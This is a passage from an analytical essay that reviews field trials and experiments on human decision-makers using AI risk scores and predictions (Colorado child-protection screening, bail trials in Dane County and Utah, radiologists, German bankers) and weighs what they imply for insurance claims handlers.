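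De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that workers could still open the underlying records, which showed the family's correct history, and that they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The investigators who worked with Michigan's MiDAS had neither the missing data nor a better rule to apply. The finding is likely to carry over to claims if handlers can open documents such as a plumber's invoice and have time to read them. It is less certain that trainees who have always worked with an AI would do as well as the Allegheny workers.

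### Aims that a score leaves out

A risk score predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes, not whether intervening would help. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people awaiting trial who are equally likely to commit a crime if released. Requiring a cash deposit might prevent the crime in one case and make no difference in the other. Fraud scores have the same limitation. Two claims may each have a 30% chance of being fraudulent, but if one claimant has already thrown away the cabinets they claimed for, investigating that claim may reveal nothing and only delay payment.

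The Colorado workers may have understood this. Many children with high scores had already had a recent investigation, so another one might have achieved little. Workers could also consider fairness. The researchers estimate that following the score alone would have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without it. But workers without the score investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children. That gap almost disappeared when workers had the score, though the trial included only about 170 Black children, so the size of this change is uncertain.

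A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether a recommendation helped a judge to weigh such aims. *Man and machine* describes it as the first randomised field trial of how AI risk assessments affect judges' decisions. The trial assigned cases over 30 months between 2017 and 2019, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025). The judge decided whether to release each person on a promise to return or to require cash bail, and saw the recommendation in a random half of cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 first arrests.

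Random assignment gets around the selective labels problem here because both halves contain about the same number of people who would have behaved well if released without bail. Suppose there are 700 of them in every 1,000 cases. If the judge releases 550 of them without the recommendation and 570 with it, then 20 fewer people must have faced unnecessary bail with the recommendation, even though nobody can identify them.

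An insurer could use the same method to test whether AI advice helps its handlers. Suppose it hides the advice on 10,000 claims and shows it on another 10,000, chosen at random. Without the advice, handlers pay 8,000 claims and repairers later find that 600 were invalid, which leaves 7,400 correct payments. With the advice, handlers pay 8,100 and 500 were invalid, which leaves 7,600. Since the two halves contain about the same number of valid claims, the advice prevented about 200 wrongful denials and 100 wrongful payments. The insurer can estimate this without re-examining any denied claims, but it needs a large sample, because with 1,000 claims in each half, chance could easily produce gaps of the same proportion.

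In Dane County, seeing the recommendations did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong. The judge agreed with them in 75% of cases after seeing them and in 70% of cases without seeing them. The judge did improve on the recommendations in one respect, requiring unnecessary cash bail less often than the court would have if it had followed them automatically.

The judge's advantage may come partly from being more lenient. In the cases without advice, the system would have recommended cash bail in 37% and the judge required it in 25%. The bail study by Angelova and colleagues found that most judges did worse than an algorithm when release rates were held equal. The two results don't contradict each other, because a judge can be right to reject a system's strictness and still be worse at ranking people by risk. The Dane County result also covers only one judge.

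Imai and colleagues analyse a newer trial of the same scoring system in Utah, with 9,855 cases. It resembles claims handling more closely because the judges decided from files on a screen, without a hearing. The judges were stricter than the system. They required cash bail where the system recommended release in 53% of all cases decided without its advice and 46% of those decided with it. The more harm one attributes to cash bail itself, the better the decisions made with the advice look. Under some other weightings of the costs, the data can't show which decisions were better.

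In a similar trial of claims advice, the verdict could likewise depend on the costs the insurer assigns to wrongful denials and wrongful payments.

### Noise and misplaced confidence

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), a working paper revised in November 2025, directly compares radiologists, AI, and radiologists who use AI. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients, with or without an AI's prediction and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers treated the combined opinion of five experienced specialists as the correct answer.

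The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's, so they were not ignoring it. Their accuracy improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that a patient had no abnormality, and fell when its prediction was uncertain. Access to the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' errors by about 4%.

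The researchers calculate that someone who combined each radiologist's reading with the AI's prediction in the best way would be more accurate than 86% of radiologists. The radiologists missed this gain partly because they gave the AI's prediction only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. They also treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same image.

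The second mistake can move people's estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of leaks turn out to be gradual. From a photograph of the stain, a handler puts the chance at 50% and an AI puts it at 30%. Since 30% is well above 10%, a handler who treats the AI's estimate as new evidence will become more suspicious, and by strict arithmetic should move to 79%. But the AI's estimate is only a lower reading of the same stain, so the handler should probably move down from 50%. Similarly, when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, where correct reasoning would have lowered them.

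Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can learn to avoid these mistakes, cases should usually go either to the AI or to a person who doesn't see the AI's answer. For one common finding on chest X-rays, the AI should decide nearly all cases if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If the cost is very high, people should be involved in about half the cases, mostly without the AI.

The experiment may understate what experienced users can do. Participants received instructions and 50 practice examples, but they did not have months of experience with this AI or learn how their cases turned out. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference, so lack of effort is probably not the main explanation for their performance.

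Bankers in a German experiment also changed the AI's answers without improving them. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), 27 bankers each recommended whether customers should invest in ten personal loans, after seeing an AI's rating of the risk. Their recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of cases and were 3 percentage points less accurate, a difference small enough to be due to chance. These figures imply that about 45% of the bankers' changes were right.

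In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Grimon and Mills think their result fits this pattern, because the social workers had important information and knew that the score lacked it.

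The meta-analysis averages results from many different tasks, so its average can't be used to predict the result in a particular claims department. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, loan evaluators who formed their own opinions first improved on a very accurate algorithm. But the meta-analysis is a good reason not to assume that adding a handler to an accurate AI will improve accuracy.

### The customer's trust

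A person's involvement may affect how customers respond to a decision even if it doesn't make the decision more accurate. Yang and colleagues passed the loan advice from their experiment to customers at two branches of the bank. They gave each customer €100 to invest in each of ten loans, told them they might receive the real outcome of one decision, and let them decide before and after seeing the advice. The analysis covers 130 customers. They randomly told some customers that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a banker working with an AI. A third group received the same advice as the second but heard only about the banker.

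Customers followed the advice about 15 percentage points more often when it came from a banker working with an AI than from the AI alone. The advice differed slightly between these groups, but a gap remained for the four loans on which it was identical (79% against 68%). Customers trusted the banker about equally whether or not they knew about the AI, so a belief that the two made a better team probably doesn't explain the gap. A follow-up online experiment suggests that a person's involvement made the advice feel more trustworthy.

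The advice was right for seven of the ten loans, and the researchers report that customers benefited from following it more often. A claim denial is different because the insurer keeps the money. Adding a handler's name may spare customers a pointless appeal when the denial is correct, but it harms them if it makes them accept a wrong one. For example, if an insurer wrongly denies 1,000 claims, 12% of those customers might appeal, all successfully. If a handler's name reduced that to 10%, another 20 people would lose money they were owed.

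The bank's customers also chose whether to invest, while a claimant has no choice about the insurer's first decision. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that people prefer to hear from a person, but little about how they would react to a refusal. Claimants might have better reason to trust a handler who explains the reason for a refusal and listens to their reply than one who only signs the decision, though the experiment did not test this.

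### How claims differ from these cases

The Colorado social workers could always add something to the score, because it didn't take the new report into account. An AI that recommends a decision on a claim may have read the owner's account, the photographs and the invoice as well as the policy history. A handler who only rereads that file is much like a radiologist looking at the same X-ray as the AI, while one who phones the plumber is more like the social workers, because the call can add information the AI didn't have. The Colorado trial is therefore better evidence for giving handlers time to collect facts than for having them reread the same documents.

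The software in these studies is also simpler or older than what insurers can now buy. The X-ray model dates from 2019, and the bail system adds up points for nine facts about a person's age and criminal history. A current model would probably misread fewer documents, leaving a second reader fewer mistakes to correct. Someone would still have to ask the plumber about anything the documents leave out.

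The amount at stake affects how much review is worth paying for. If five social workers discuss a report for 15 minutes, they use 75 minutes of staff time, which would cost £100 at £80 an hour. That may be well worth paying to avoid wrongly denying a £10,000 claim, but it is a quarter of the value of a £400 claim. Nobody knows how much of the benefit in Colorado came from the group discussion, so a single handler who sees a similar score might gain less.

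Child-protection workers and claims handlers also face different scrutiny. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that people rely less blindly on automation when they have to answer to others for their decisions. Child-protection workers know that a wrong decision may lead to a serious injury or a death, but a claims handler may never hear again about a wrongful denial that nobody appeals.

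Handlers may also have less freedom to use what they know than the social workers and bankers in these studies. The Colorado workers faced no professional consequences for ignoring the score, and the German bankers earned money for correct recommendations, but naviHealth's coordinators had a target for staying close to the algorithm's projections. A social worker with a similar target would have had to investigate the highest-scoring children, whatever the new report said.
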